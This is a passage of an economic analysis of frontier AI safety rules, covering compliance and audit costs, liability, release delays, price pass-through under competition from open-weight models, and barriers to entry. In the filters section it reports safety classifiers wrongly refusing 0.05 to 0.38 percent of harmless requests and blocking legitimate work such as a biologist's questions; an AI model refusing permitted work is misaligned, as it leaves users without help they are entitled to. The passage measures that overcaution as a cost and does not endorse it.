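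*Frontier AI Auditing* would also change who pays. At its third level, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditors, to keep them independent. The developer would no longer be the direct legal payer, though a government could still recover the money through a levy on the industry.

### Security and liability

Guarding a model's weights costs about the same whether the model answers a thousand requests or a billion, although each extra data centre is one more place to guard. The Future Society's tally omits this cost, and protection against a foreign intelligence service could well cost more than all the paperwork and testing together. But a closed developer would have to protect its weights even without the rules, since a thief could sell access to the model without paying for its training, as any host can with GLM-5.2. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have this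 expense after release.

Expected liability is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. A developer with a one-in-ten chance each year of California's maximum $1 million fine has an expected annual cost of $100,000. Illinois, like New York, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and Freeman Mathis & Gary note that only the Illinois attorney general can sue under that state's law. The European Union's maximum is 3 percent of turnover, or $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, so a 1 percent chance of the full fine each year has an expected annual cost of $6 million. People injured by a model may be able to sue under ordinary law whether or not frontier rules exist, so most of that liability is not a cost of the rules.

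### Filters and refusals

The clearest cost that grows with use is running a filter on each request, and this has become far cheaper. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes software that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but it needed 23.7 percent more computing power and refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests.

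Anthropic then tried a classifier that reads each request together with its answer, which more than halved the number of successful attacks but raised computing by 50 percent. The company reduced the added computing by checking in two stages. First, a small program called a probe checks numbers the model already computes while it writes, which takes almost no extra computing. Only the conversations that the probe flags go to a slower, more accurate classifier. The final system adds about 1 percent to computing, and over a month of real use it refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests.

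Anthropic made these measurements of its own product, though *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system, was presented at a leading machine-learning conference. The measurements also concern a narrow subject. Few customers ask how to make nerve agents, but many programmers ask questions that would also help a hacker, so a filter against hacking will probably block more legitimate work.

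Suppose a developer spends $5 to serve a million output tokens, slightly more than hosts charge for GLM-5.2. The older filter would add $1.19 to that cost, and the newer one would add $0.05. OpenAI charges $30 for the same number of tokens.

Refusals frustrate users and lose sales. If a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue lost only the sales it refused, a refusal rate of 0.05 percent would cost it $10 million a year, and a rate of 0.38 percent would cost it $76 million. The true loss could be larger because the same people are refused repeatedly. A biologist whose ordinary questions keep getting blocked may move all her work to another model.

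### A worked example at three sizes

Suppose a developer releases four models a year and spends $1.5 million on testing and documenting each, about what The Future Society estimated. It also pays $5 million for a deep audit, $6 million for twenty compliance staff and $3 million for lawyers and regulators' fees. Its fixed costs total $20 million a year, excluding the cost of securing model weights. The table applies this total to developers of three sizes and adds the cost of filters, assuming that serving customers takes 40 percent of revenue.

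| Yearly revenue | $20 million fixed cost, as share of revenue | Filter adding 1% to serving costs | Filter adding 23.7% to serving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | $80 million (0.4%) | $1.9 billion (9.5%) |
| $1 billion | 2% | $4 million (0.4%) | $95 million (9.5%) |
| $100 million | 20% | $0.4 million (0.4%) | $9.5 million (9.5%) |

As a share of revenue, the fixed cost is 200 times as large for the smallest developer as for the largest, while the filter takes the same share from all three. For the largest, even the cheap filter costs four times as much as the audits, tests and staff that make up the fixed cost. The filter and the fixed cost are equal at a revenue of $5 billion. The 20 percent in the bottom row assumes a rule without a size threshold. Under the three state laws, a developer with $100 million in revenue would have only the basic duties and would not need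 an audit.

Supporters of SB 53 told the state Senate that the companies it covers spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars training their most advanced models. Compliance costs of $20 million would be 4 percent of a $500 million training run and 1 percent of a $2 billion run. They would be more than three times the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for the final run of its base model, although that run was far too small for the American laws to cover.

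A law can also turn a fixed cost into one that grows with sales. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) describes a proposed ballot measure that would have set up a commission on frontier AI, at a cost to the state of tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies would have paid most of that through annual charges of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue. If each developer in the table earned 15 percent of its revenue there, the largest would have paid up to $15 million and the smallest up to $75,000, which is the same share of revenue for both.

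### Pricing a 30-day delay

The three state laws set no waiting period before a release. The White House framework does, for companies that take part, and for a large developer the wait could cost more than all its paperwork. The loss depends on how much the new model would have added to sales, since customers can go on buying the old one in the meantime:

cost of delay ≈ extra yearly revenue × share left after serving costs × days of delay ÷ 365

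Suppose the $20 billion developer expects a new model to raise its revenue by 15 percent, or $3 billion a year, and keeps 60 percent of that after serving costs. A 30-day delay then costs it $3 billion × 0.6 × 30 ÷ 365, or about $148 million, which is more than seven times the assumed fixed cost for the whole year. If the model raised revenue by only 5 percent, the delay would cost $49 million.

The calculation treats the month of sales as permanently lost. That is right if a rival's next release will end the model's best selling period on the same date regardless of the delay. If the whole selling period instead moves back 30 days, the developer loses only a month's return on the money, about $15 million at 10 percent a year on $1.8 billion. But customers who leave during the wait may stay away, and losing 1 percent of revenue to a rival for a year would add $120 million. A 30-day wait also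 uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the closed models' lead over the best free ones.

Some of the wait would have happened anyway. Developers hand over near-final models, so if a developer would have spent 20 of the 30 days on its own tests, the review adds only ten days and about $49 million. Z.ai, which had no American review to pass, held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

The formula also leaves out the limits on staff access during the review. A laboratory that relies on its newest model to write code and run experiments loses some of that work for a month.

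### What developers would have spent anyway

A compliance expense is a cost of a rule only if the company would not have spent the money without the rule. The large laboratories were testing their models and publishing safety frameworks before any state required it. SB 53's supporters described its duties as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They were lobbying for the bill, but the design of the laws largely supports their claim. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, SB 53 leaves it to companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that a developer can meet the RAISE Act's reporting duty through a system card, the document that laboratories already publish about a new model's abilities and tests.

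With adjustments, one framework should also work in both California and New York, because New York amended its law to follow California's more closely, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

Suppose that, for the developer with $20 billion in revenue, $14 million of the $20 million compliance cost pays for tests and staff it had before the laws passed. The laws then add $6 million, or 0.03 percent of revenue, and most of that would go to the audit and the regulators' fees. A company that never had a safety programme would have to add the whole $20 million, so the same duty can cost a newcomer more both in dollars and as a share of revenue.

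The cost of a rule depends on what a company would have done without it, which is hard to know. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* reports that Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the act, pointed to the safety plans that many large AI companies had promised voluntarily. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise, and competition from free models gives it a reason to. AEI sees holding developers to such commitments as an advantage of compulsory transparency. If a developer wants to cut its testing budget and the law prevents it, the same $14 million becomes a cost of the law, even though the duties and the spending haven't changed. Some of the "voluntary" spending may also have been a cost of the rule from the start, because a laboratory may have built its safety team partly in anticipation of regulation.

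The Illinois audit used to be the clearest case of added spending. Now even that case is less clear, because the six signatories of the September accord with the White House promised to hire outside auditors a year before the Illinois requirement begins. If they keep the promise and the auditors do similar work, the Illinois law will add little to their costs. If the accord lapses, the audit will again be an expense imposed only by the law.

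## When regulated developers can raise prices and when they absorb the cost

A developer that pays for an audit, or for a filter on every request, will want to pass the cost on to its customers. Whether it does depends on whether the cost grows with sales and how customers would respond to a higher price. Suppose a rule adds $0.50 to the cost of serving a million tokens. This figure keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is about ten times what Anthropic's newer filter would add to a model that costs $5 per million tokens to serve.

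### How a competitive market splits a cost

In the simplest market, many sellers offer the same thing, as the hosts of GLM-5.2 do. How buyers and sellers split a cost there depends on elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 percent. If demand has an elasticity of 1, buyers buy 1 percent less when the price rises by 1 percent. If supply has an elasticity of 2, sellers offer 2 percent less when the price they receive falls by 1 percent.

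When the $0.50 cost arrives, buyers pay part of it through a higher price, and sellers lose the rest. Buyers then cut their purchases and sellers cut their output, and the market settles where the two cuts match:

buyers' part × demand elasticity = sellers' part × supply elasticity

The two parts add up to the whole cost, so the buyers' part, as a fraction of the total, is:

pass-through = 1 ÷ (1 + demand elasticity ÷ supply elasticity)

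In a competitive market, the share of a cost increase passed on to buyers is 1 ÷ (1 + demand elasticity ÷ supply elasticity). With a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 2, that share is 1 ÷ 1.5, or two-thirds. If costs rise by $0.50 per unit, buyers pay about $0.33 more and sellers absorb the other $0.17. *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2013) extends this formula to sellers with market power.

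Now suppose the rule covers only firms that supply 50 of every 100 units sold. If the price rises by 1 percent, buyers purchase one fewer unit in total, and the unregulated firms, which have no new cost, supply one more. Regulated firms therefore lose two of their 50 units, or 4 percent, so they face a demand elasticity of 4 even though the market's is still 1. Pass-through falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4 ÷ 2), or one-third, and buyers pay only $0.17 more.

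If unregulated firms could expand without limit at the same cost, pass-through would fall to zero. The common claim that free foreign models force regulated developers to absorb the cost of safety rules rests on this reasoning. Companies that host models come fairly close to meeting this condition. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted 27 companies serving models at the start of 2025 and 90 by the end of it. But capacity can run short temporarily. Taboga notes that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its server capacity.

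The formula also assumes that everyone sells the same product, but the output of Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol differs, and some buyers care a great deal about the difference.

### Why an audit fee leaves prices alone

A fixed cost doesn't change a developer's most profitable price. Suppose a developer can sell 100 million units at $10 or 80 million at $11, and each unit costs $4 to serve. It earns $600 million at $10 and $560 million at $11. If a rule adds $20 million in audit and staff costs, those profits fall to $580 million and $540 million. The developer still earns more at $10, so it keeps that price and absorbs the cost.

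A developer that can't raise prices can pay for the audit out of profit, pay its staff less, or run fewer experiments. But it may have no profit to use. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate how fast models lose their commercial value. At the faster of their rates, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models lost more value in 2025 than the companies had left after paying for inference. In such a company, either investors cover the cost by putting in more money or the company does less research.

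A fixed cost can still burden customers by delaying new models. Zhang and colleagues model a developer that pays a fixed sum for each release, including its evaluation and safety work. The developer holds back small improvements until together they justify that sum, so a higher sum means longer gaps between releases. Customers pay the same price but use the older model for longer.

The effect is probably slight for a large laboratory. The same study implies that a model version with a 60 percent margin recovers a fixed cost if its annualized revenue one month after launch is about three times that cost. Recovering a $1.5 million testing bill would take annualized revenue of $4 million to $5 million.

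### When every buyer has the same limit

A cost that grows with use changes the most profitable price, unless something holds the price down. Suppose a closed model costs $4 per million tokens to serve, hosts charge $1 to run the free model, and every buyer thinks the closed model's extra quality is worth $9. The developer can charge at most $10, because above that every buyer would do better to switch to the free model.

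The rule raises the developer's serving cost from $4 to $4.50. The price stays at $10, so the developer absorbs the whole increase and its margin falls from $6 to $5.50. It would keep absorbing further increases until its cost reached $10.

This result depends on the rule not covering the free model. If hosts had to bear the same cost, they would charge $1.50, the ceiling would rise to $10.50, and the developer could pass on the full $0.50. The ceiling would also rise if buyers valued the safety work itself. A hospital that paid $0.50 more for an audited model would in effect be paying for the audit.

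A better free model would hurt the developer much more than the rule does. If the next open release cut the value of the closed model's extra quality from $9 to $6, the developer would have to charge $7 and lose $3 on every unit.

Buyers differ in how much they will pay before switching to the free model, which affects whether a developer absorbs a cost. Suppose that 60 of 100 buyers will pay up to $10 and the other 40 will pay up to $18, and that serving each buyer costs the developer $4. The developer earns $600 at a price of $10, when everyone buys, and $560 at $18, when only the 40 buy, so it charges $10. If a rule adds $0.50 per buyer, these profits fall to $550 and $540, and the developer keeps its price at $10. If the added cost is $1, they fall to $500 and $520, so the developer raises its price to $18 and the other 60 buyers move to the free model. A developer that fully absorbed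 the cost of one rule could therefore respond to the next by raising its price and losing its price-sensitive customers.

In practice, a lab can avoid that jump by selling several models. Anthropic sells Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and OpenAI sells Sol, Terra and Luna, so each can raise the price of its best model without raising the price of the one that competes with free alternatives.

### When tastes vary smoothly

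Economists often model choices between products, such as cars, with logit demand, which assumes that each buyer has personal reasons to prefer one product and that these vary smoothly across buyers. With one closed seller and a free model at a fixed price, the seller's share of buyers follows this equation:

share ÷ (1 − share) = e^(a − b × price)

Here *a* measures how much buyers like the closed model on average, and *b* how strongly they react to its price.

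If the developer adds a cent to its price, it gains a cent from every buyer who stays and loses its whole margin on every buyer who leaves. In a logit market, the fraction of all buyers who leave is b × share × (1 − share) for each dollar added. At the most profitable price the gain and the loss cancel out, which gives:

margin = 1 ÷ (b × (1 − share))

When the serving cost rises, the developer raises its price and some buyers leave. Its share falls, and by this equation a smaller share goes with a smaller margin, so the price rises by less than the cost. For each dollar on the price, the margin shrinks by share ÷ (1 − share) dollars. That leads to:

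price rise = cost rise − price rise × share ÷ (1 − share)

pass-through = 1 − share

A developer with 40 percent of buyers therefore passes on 60 percent of the added cost, or $0.30. If its price was originally $10 and its cost $4, it now charges about $10.30, and its share drops to about 38 percent.

The developer's profit per hundred potential buyers falls from $240 to about $220. It would have lost the same $20 by keeping its price at $10 and paying the extra $0.50 on all 40 sales. Because $10 was already the most profitable price, the extra $0.30 from the buyers who stay roughly equals the margin lost on those who leave. Weyl and Fabinger show that any monopolist facing a small added cost loses about the full amount of that cost. Buyers also pay more, so the combined burden exceeds the cost.

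The results differ greatly when one assumption changes at a time. In every row below, the price starts at $10, the serving cost starts at $4, and the rule adds $0.50.

| Buyers, and who is bound by the rule | Rise in price | Developer's loss per unit it was selling |
|---|---|---|
| Identical buyers; only the closed developer | $0 | $0.50 |
| Identical buyers; the developer and the free model's hosts | $0.50 | $0 |
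| Varied tastes; one closed developer with 40% of buyers | $0.30 | about $0.50 |
| Varied tastes; one closed developer with 20% of buyers | $0.40 | about $0.50 |
| Varied tastes; three closed developers with 27% each | $0.46 | about $0.16 |
| Varied tastes, with buyers who react to percentage changes in price; one closed developer with 40% | $0.47 | about $0.50 |

The row with the 20 percent share contradicts the common claim. A stronger free rival takes customers from the developer and lowers its profit, but the customers who stay are the ones who most prefer the closed model, and they pay a larger part of any new cost.

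The shares in the three-developer row are roughly those that Zhang and colleagues use for the first half of 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. When a rule binds all three developers, a customer who leaves one finds that the other two have raised their prices too. Each developer can therefore pass on most of the cost and absorb only about a third. A frontier rule is closer to this case than to a cost that falls on one company.

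The last row differs from the 40 percent row above it only in the shape of demand, and the price rise goes from $0.30 to $0.47. Zhang and colleagues use the last row's shape of demand. At the top of their range for price sensitivity, a developer with a 40 percent share would raise its price by $0.60, more than the rule cost it.

A free rival forces a developer to absorb the cost if a large group of customers is close to leaving at today's price. If only a few are, the developer raises its price and loses them.

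### What the usage data show about price

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest estimate of how strongly buyers respond to price. The paper, by staff at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, compares models by what users actually paid and how much they used them. A 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use.

The study's estimate can't be how much use a single developer would lose by raising its price. If a company could double its price and lose only about 4 percent of its use, every developer would have done so long ago. The study compares different models in one period, and expensive models tend to be better, so the extra use that quality brings hides the use that a high price drives away. The study makes no claim about cause.

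Demirer and colleagues held quality constant by looking at the same open-weight model sold by several hosts at different prices, using 32,539 daily observations. Within the same model, a 1 percent higher price went with about 1.1 percent less use. Without any adjustment for differences between models, the figure was 0.55 percent.

Even that response is modest, given that the weights are identical and a customer can change hosts in minutes. Part of it may not come from customers, because OpenRouter's software automatically sends many requests to a cheaper host. The estimate also measures how people choose between hosts, so it could not include closed models, whose prices are almost the same wherever customers buy them.

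Zhang and colleagues have the most direct evidence on closed models, although their three methods give different estimates. Across paid models of similar measured capability, a 1 percent higher price goes with about 0.7 percent less use. This comparison probably understates the response, as in the OpenRouter study, because benchmarks miss some of what makes an expensive model better. Tracking closed models whose own list prices changed gives about 0.9 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 0.4 to 1.5. The third method infers the response from profit margins, assuming that developers already charge the most profitable price. The median developer in the data keeps 73 percent of the price after serving costs, and that margin maximizes profit only if a 1 percent price increase reduces use by about 1.4 percent.

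Customers also take time to respond to a price change. In the same study, about 12 percent of the remaining adjustment happens each week, so roughly half of the response comes within the first month and nearly nine-tenths within four months. Closed developers changed a model's list price in fewer than 5 percent of the months it was on sale, and Claude Sonnet 4 launched at the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer that faced a new cost halfway through a model's life would therefore probably absorb it at first and recover what it could in the price of the next model. It would not wait long, because the typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks.

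Incumbents appear to have pricing power. At equal benchmark scores, open models cost about 87 to 90 percent less than closed ones, yet in late 2025 they accounted for less than 30 percent of the tokens Demirer and colleagues tracked. On Microsoft Azure, more than half the companies used a single model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90 percent of their work to one model.

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked usage on OpenRouter after new models launched. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew users from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no visible effect on DeepSeek or GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a well-known coding test, 72.9 percent against 60.4. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to bring in new usage without taking any from competitors. Fradkin had only three months of data on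 a few launches, and he left open how users respond to price. His coding examples are also mixed evidence, because the same apps used several models side by side, which makes it easy to shift some work to a cheaper one.

Pricing power varies by task. Zhang and colleagues find that capability affects the choice of model about six times as much in programming as in trivia. Across all uses, their estimates imply that a six-month lead in capability offsets a price two to eight times as high. A regulated developer can probably pass on safety costs to programmers, but for trivia it offers almost nothing that a free model lacks.

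### A comparison with factories' energy bills

No one has yet measured what happened to model prices after a safety rule took effect, so the best evidence on pass-through comes from other industries. In *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing* (2020), the economists Sharat Ganapati, Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker used changes in energy prices to study how manufacturers respond when their unit costs rise. For a handful of products, including cement, bread and plywood, manufacturers passed on an average of about 70 percent of the increase to customers in the short to medium run. Buyers' share of the total burden was 25 to 75 percent smaller than a simple model of full pass-through would predict.

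The 70 percent figure is probably too high for a developer with a free foreign rival. Energy prices rise for domestic competitors at about the same time, as in the three-developer row of the table, and ready-mixed concrete isn't shipped across oceans. Plywood and cement do face imports, but buyers have to pay to transport them. A company can replace a closed model with GLM-5.2 without any shipping cost. But two AI models differ much more than plywood from two mills, which helps the developer raise prices.

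### What investors did when DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 appeared

If a developer must absorb a cost or loses pricing power, its owners expect lower profits and its share price should fall. Taboga's October 2026 study at Italy's central bank compares how the market reacted to two Chinese open-weight models. The main indices moved by almost the same amount both times, with the Nasdaq 100 falling 3.0 percent around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and 3.1 percent around the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

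The heaviest losses fell on different companies in January 2025 and July 2026. In January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17.0 percent and an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1 percent, while Meta rose slightly. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, and investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips. In July 2026 Nvidia fell only 4.6 percent, while other Chinese laboratories fell much further. Z.ai (still listed as Zhipu AI) fell 35.1 percent and MiniMax fell 17.1 percent. Kimi K3 was not especially cheap, so Taboga interprets its release as news that one more company could supply a model near the frontier.

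Futures tied to the value of OpenAI fell 5.0 percent, and those tied to Anthropic fell 1.8 percent. These futures are listed on cryptocurrency exchanges and few people trade them, so their prices are a rough guide at best. Shares of Alibaba and Tencent, which publish their own models but earn most of their money elsewhere, hardly moved.

Taboga explains the pattern by what a company sells besides the model. Customers of the large American laboratories buy a working service, with tools, reliable servers and a contract, and they would have to rebuild their integrations to leave. Banks, hospitals and governments also need a supplier they can hold legally responsible, which they don't get by downloading a model from Hugging Face. These ties raise the price at which a customer would leave, so the laboratories can pass on costs more easily. Z.ai and MiniMax had less protection against losing customers,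 even though hardly any of the American safety duties apply to them.

Taboga does not claim that the releases caused the falls. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July investors were also reacting to the war between the United States and Iran and to a wider fall in chip stocks. The choice of dates to compare is partly a matter of judgement, since the market took several days to react to R1. Neither event was a change in safety rules, so the study is evidence about which companies are exposed to a free competitor, but not about how much of a compliance cost they would absorb.

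Its usage figures are another reason to be cautious about the incumbents' strength. The share of OpenRouter traffic going to closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 64 percent in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026, although total use of those models grew almost fortyfold.

### Do free models discourage the next frontier model?

A developer that cannot raise its price has less money for the next training run, and investors may stop funding it. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now leads strategic futures at OpenAI, made this argument on X in July 2026, the day after Kimi K3's release. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and wrote that they "deter further AI capex" (capital spending). He thought that if they came to dominate, the probable outcome would be "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as a public service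 because no company can profit from building it.

Ball did not spell out the steps, but they follow from the price ceiling. Months after a company spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, anyone can download a model nearly as good, and the ceiling on the company's price drops towards the cost of serving. Investors who foresee this will fund less training. Ball also noted that Kimi K3 uses many tokens, which makes it more expensive to run and would leave the ceiling higher than its free weights suggest. The Interconnects article *Kimi K3* adds that many people who shape the debate have reasons to play down the best open models, and that Ball personally supports open models but works at OpenAI.

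The International Center for Law and Economics, which is usually sceptical of regulation, published a reply on its blog within a week. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that a cheap layer of technology can make the layers around it more valuable. Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows does, became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing. The state also doesn't need to supply a public good, since companies and volunteers already supply open-source software.

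Stout also argues that Ball cannot claim both that frontier models are valuable and that free models will end investment in them. If customers keep paying for frontier models, free models are little threat to that investment. If customers switch, they have decided that the extra quality is not worth the price.

This argument is incomplete, because a product can be worth a lot to buyers while its maker earns little from it. In the price ceiling example, the better free model cut the value of the closed model's extra quality to buyers from $9 to $6, but it cut the developer's margin from $6 to $3. A training run that was worth paying for at the old margin may not be at the new one. The Linux example has a similar gap, because companies profited from the layers around Linux, while Ball worries about spending on the model itself.

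Zhang and colleagues give Ball some support. When a developer improves its model, it takes some profit from its rivals and gives users some benefit that they don't pay for. In Zhang and colleagues' economic model, the profit taken from rivals is about 74 percent of the unpaid benefit, so developers have somewhat less reason to invest than the public would want. If the best open-weight models came closer to the frontier, the figure would fall to 51 percent and the shortfall would grow. But this calculation holds rivals' strategies fixed, and a developer might invest more if a competitor were close behind. In the same economic model, if every closed developer stopped improving, each would still lose about 40 percent of its share in a year to the open-weight option alone, which gives developers a reason to keep investing.

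Spending has not fallen so far. The four largest American cloud companies planned about $325 billion of capital spending in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceed $500 billion. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, even though some took DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that AI needed fewer chips. But much of this money pays for answering requests, which requires chips for free and closed models alike, and investment in new frontier models might have grown faster without DeepSeek and Moonshot.

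In this argument, safety rules matter mainly because delaying a release shortens the time in which the developer can charge for its lead.

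## Compliance costs, size thresholds and the entry of new developers

An established laboratory can cover compliance costs from existing sales. A new developer must decide whether to start before it has any customers, so the same costs may keep it out of the market.

Suppose some founders expect to spend $200 million training their first model and give it a one-in-five chance of success. A successful model must then earn at least $1 billion to justify the investment. If a rule adds $20 million of testing and paperwork before release, that figure rises to $1.1 billion. If the founders owe the $20 million only after the model succeeds, it rises to $1.02 billion. The same $20 million therefore raises the required earnings five times as much when the founders must pay it before they know whether the model will succeed.

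### Why a company might welcome a costly rule

Fixed costs favour large firms whether or not anyone intends it. Some economists argue that large firms seek rules that impose these costs in order to gain the advantage. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He thought an industry would rather have the government keep newcomers out than give it cash, since newcomers would arrive to share the money. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new trunk airline since 1938.

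Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Limits tended to be tighter where railway hauls were short, because trucks competed best over short distances. They were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. The three factors explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel ones. Railways, farmers and road quality all seem to have influenced the limits.

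George Stigler accepted that some industries gain little from regulation because nobody can control the substitutes for their product. Bus companies, for instance, compete with carpools. A downloaded model is about as hard to police as a carpool. Stigler also noticed that small firms often do better in politics than in the market. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 percent.

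Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a rule that costs everyone money still pays for the leading firm. In their model, a large firm sets the price and many small firms follow. The large firm gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. If the large firm keeps its output steady, the price changes by this amount:

price rise = rise in small firms' marginal cost ÷ (1 + demand elasticity ÷ (small firms' market share × their supply elasticity))

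Suppose a rule adds $0.50 per unit to small firms' costs but $0.10 to the large firm's, because the large firm already does most of what the rule requires. If the small firms have 40 percent of the market and a supply elasticity of 2, and the elasticity of demand is 1, the price rises by $0.22. The large firm therefore gains $0.12 per unit after covering its added cost.

Free foreign models make demand more elastic for the firms under the rule. At an elasticity of 10, the price rises by less than $0.04 and the large firm loses about $0.06 per unit. The firm breaks even at an elasticity of 3.2.

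Zhang and colleagues' estimates for closed models, about 0.7 to 1.4, are below that point, so such a rule could still benefit a closed laboratory, especially in programming.

The formula applies to costs that grow with sales, such as running filters. The cost of an audit doesn't grow with sales, so it doesn't change a small rival's most profitable price. An audit therefore helps the large firm only if it drives the rival out of the market or stops it from entering.

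### What compliance costs did to firms elsewhere

The broadest evidence on how compliance costs vary with firm size comes from Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then used pay data from about 1.2 million American workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on regulation-related tasks. On their narrowest definition of these tasks, the average firm spent 1.34 percent.

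The share that firms spend on compliance rises with size up to about 500 employees and then falls. Firms of about 500 spent a share 47 percent higher than the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than the largest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to the exemptions that many rules give small firms, and the fall to economies of scale, since a large firm can assign its compliance work to a few specialists. They found no sign that lenient inspectors explain the pattern.

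The same pattern should appear in AI, where the state laws also exempt small developers and impose similar fixed costs on all the large ones, but the amounts could be very different. A laboratory with 500 staff, each costing $500,000, has a wage bill of $250 million. The $20 million compliance package in the earlier example would be 8 percent of that, about six times the share that the average American firm spent on all regulation. The study also leaves out the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which matters most to a newcomer.

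The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and other web technology used by more than 27,000 websites during 2018. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer outside suppliers on average. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining most.

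By the end of 2018, both measures had returned to their earlier levels overall. In advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, concentration was still 6.3 percent higher. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old suppliers because breaking the law seemed safe. The study had no clean control group, so its estimates of the later changes are less reliable than its one-week estimates.

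Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a much larger effect. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a cost that deters many launches also prevents some successes. They estimated that the lower rate of entry would eventually cut the benefit to users by 32 percent.

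Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the missing apps. In December 2017 Google announced that it would require apps to work with recent versions of Android, and it then began its first big purge of old ones. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, showed no comparable fall. The researchers add that changes to Google's review and search systems might explain part of the drop in new apps.

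That reply makes it hard to attribute the one-third figure to the law. Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers is better evidence, because Google's purge can't explain the answers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Those shares may be too low, since developers who had already quit could not answer.

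The app results don't carry over directly to frontier AI. The GDPR applied to huge numbers of tiny developers and also cut their advertising income, while SB 53 imposes its costly duties on a handful of companies. But success is hard to predict in AI too, as few people expected DeepSeek to produce a model that moved stock markets. Websites also chose large suppliers though no law required it, perhaps because these seemed safer, and a bank that buys AI may reason the same way.

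### How a revenue threshold moves the burden

Under the state laws, a developer above the compute threshold has only the basic duties until its revenue passes $500 million. At the price per operation that DeepSeek reported for V3, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million in computing. If the basic duties cost $1 million a year, one year of them would add about 0.6 percent to that cost, which would deter almost no one from entering.

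A company starts paying compliance costs when it grows past the size threshold. Suppose that its profit before these costs is 20 percent of revenue, and that crossing $500 million in revenue adds $10 million a year in audits, staff and fees.

| Yearly revenue | Profit without the duties | Profit with the duties | Duties as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $499 million | $99.8 million | $99.8 million (exempt) | 0% |
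| $501 million | $100.2 million | $90.2 million | 2.0% |
| $550 million | $110 million | $100 million | 1.8% |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $190 million | 1.0% |
| $20 billion | $4 billion | $3.99 billion | 0.05% |

The company needs another $50 million in revenue to get back to the $100 million profit it made at the threshold. If it expects revenue between $500 million and $550 million, it would make more profit by staying just below the threshold. Because every covered company pays the same dollar amount, the cost is largest as a share of revenue for companies that have just crossed the threshold.

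The $500 million threshold gives a fast-growing laboratory little reason to limit its revenue. A laboratory that doubles its revenue every year goes from $500 million to $550 million in about 50 days, while a company growing by 10 percent a year takes a full year. The duties also depend on the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing laboratory may have annual revenue close to $1 billion by the time it starts paying to comply.

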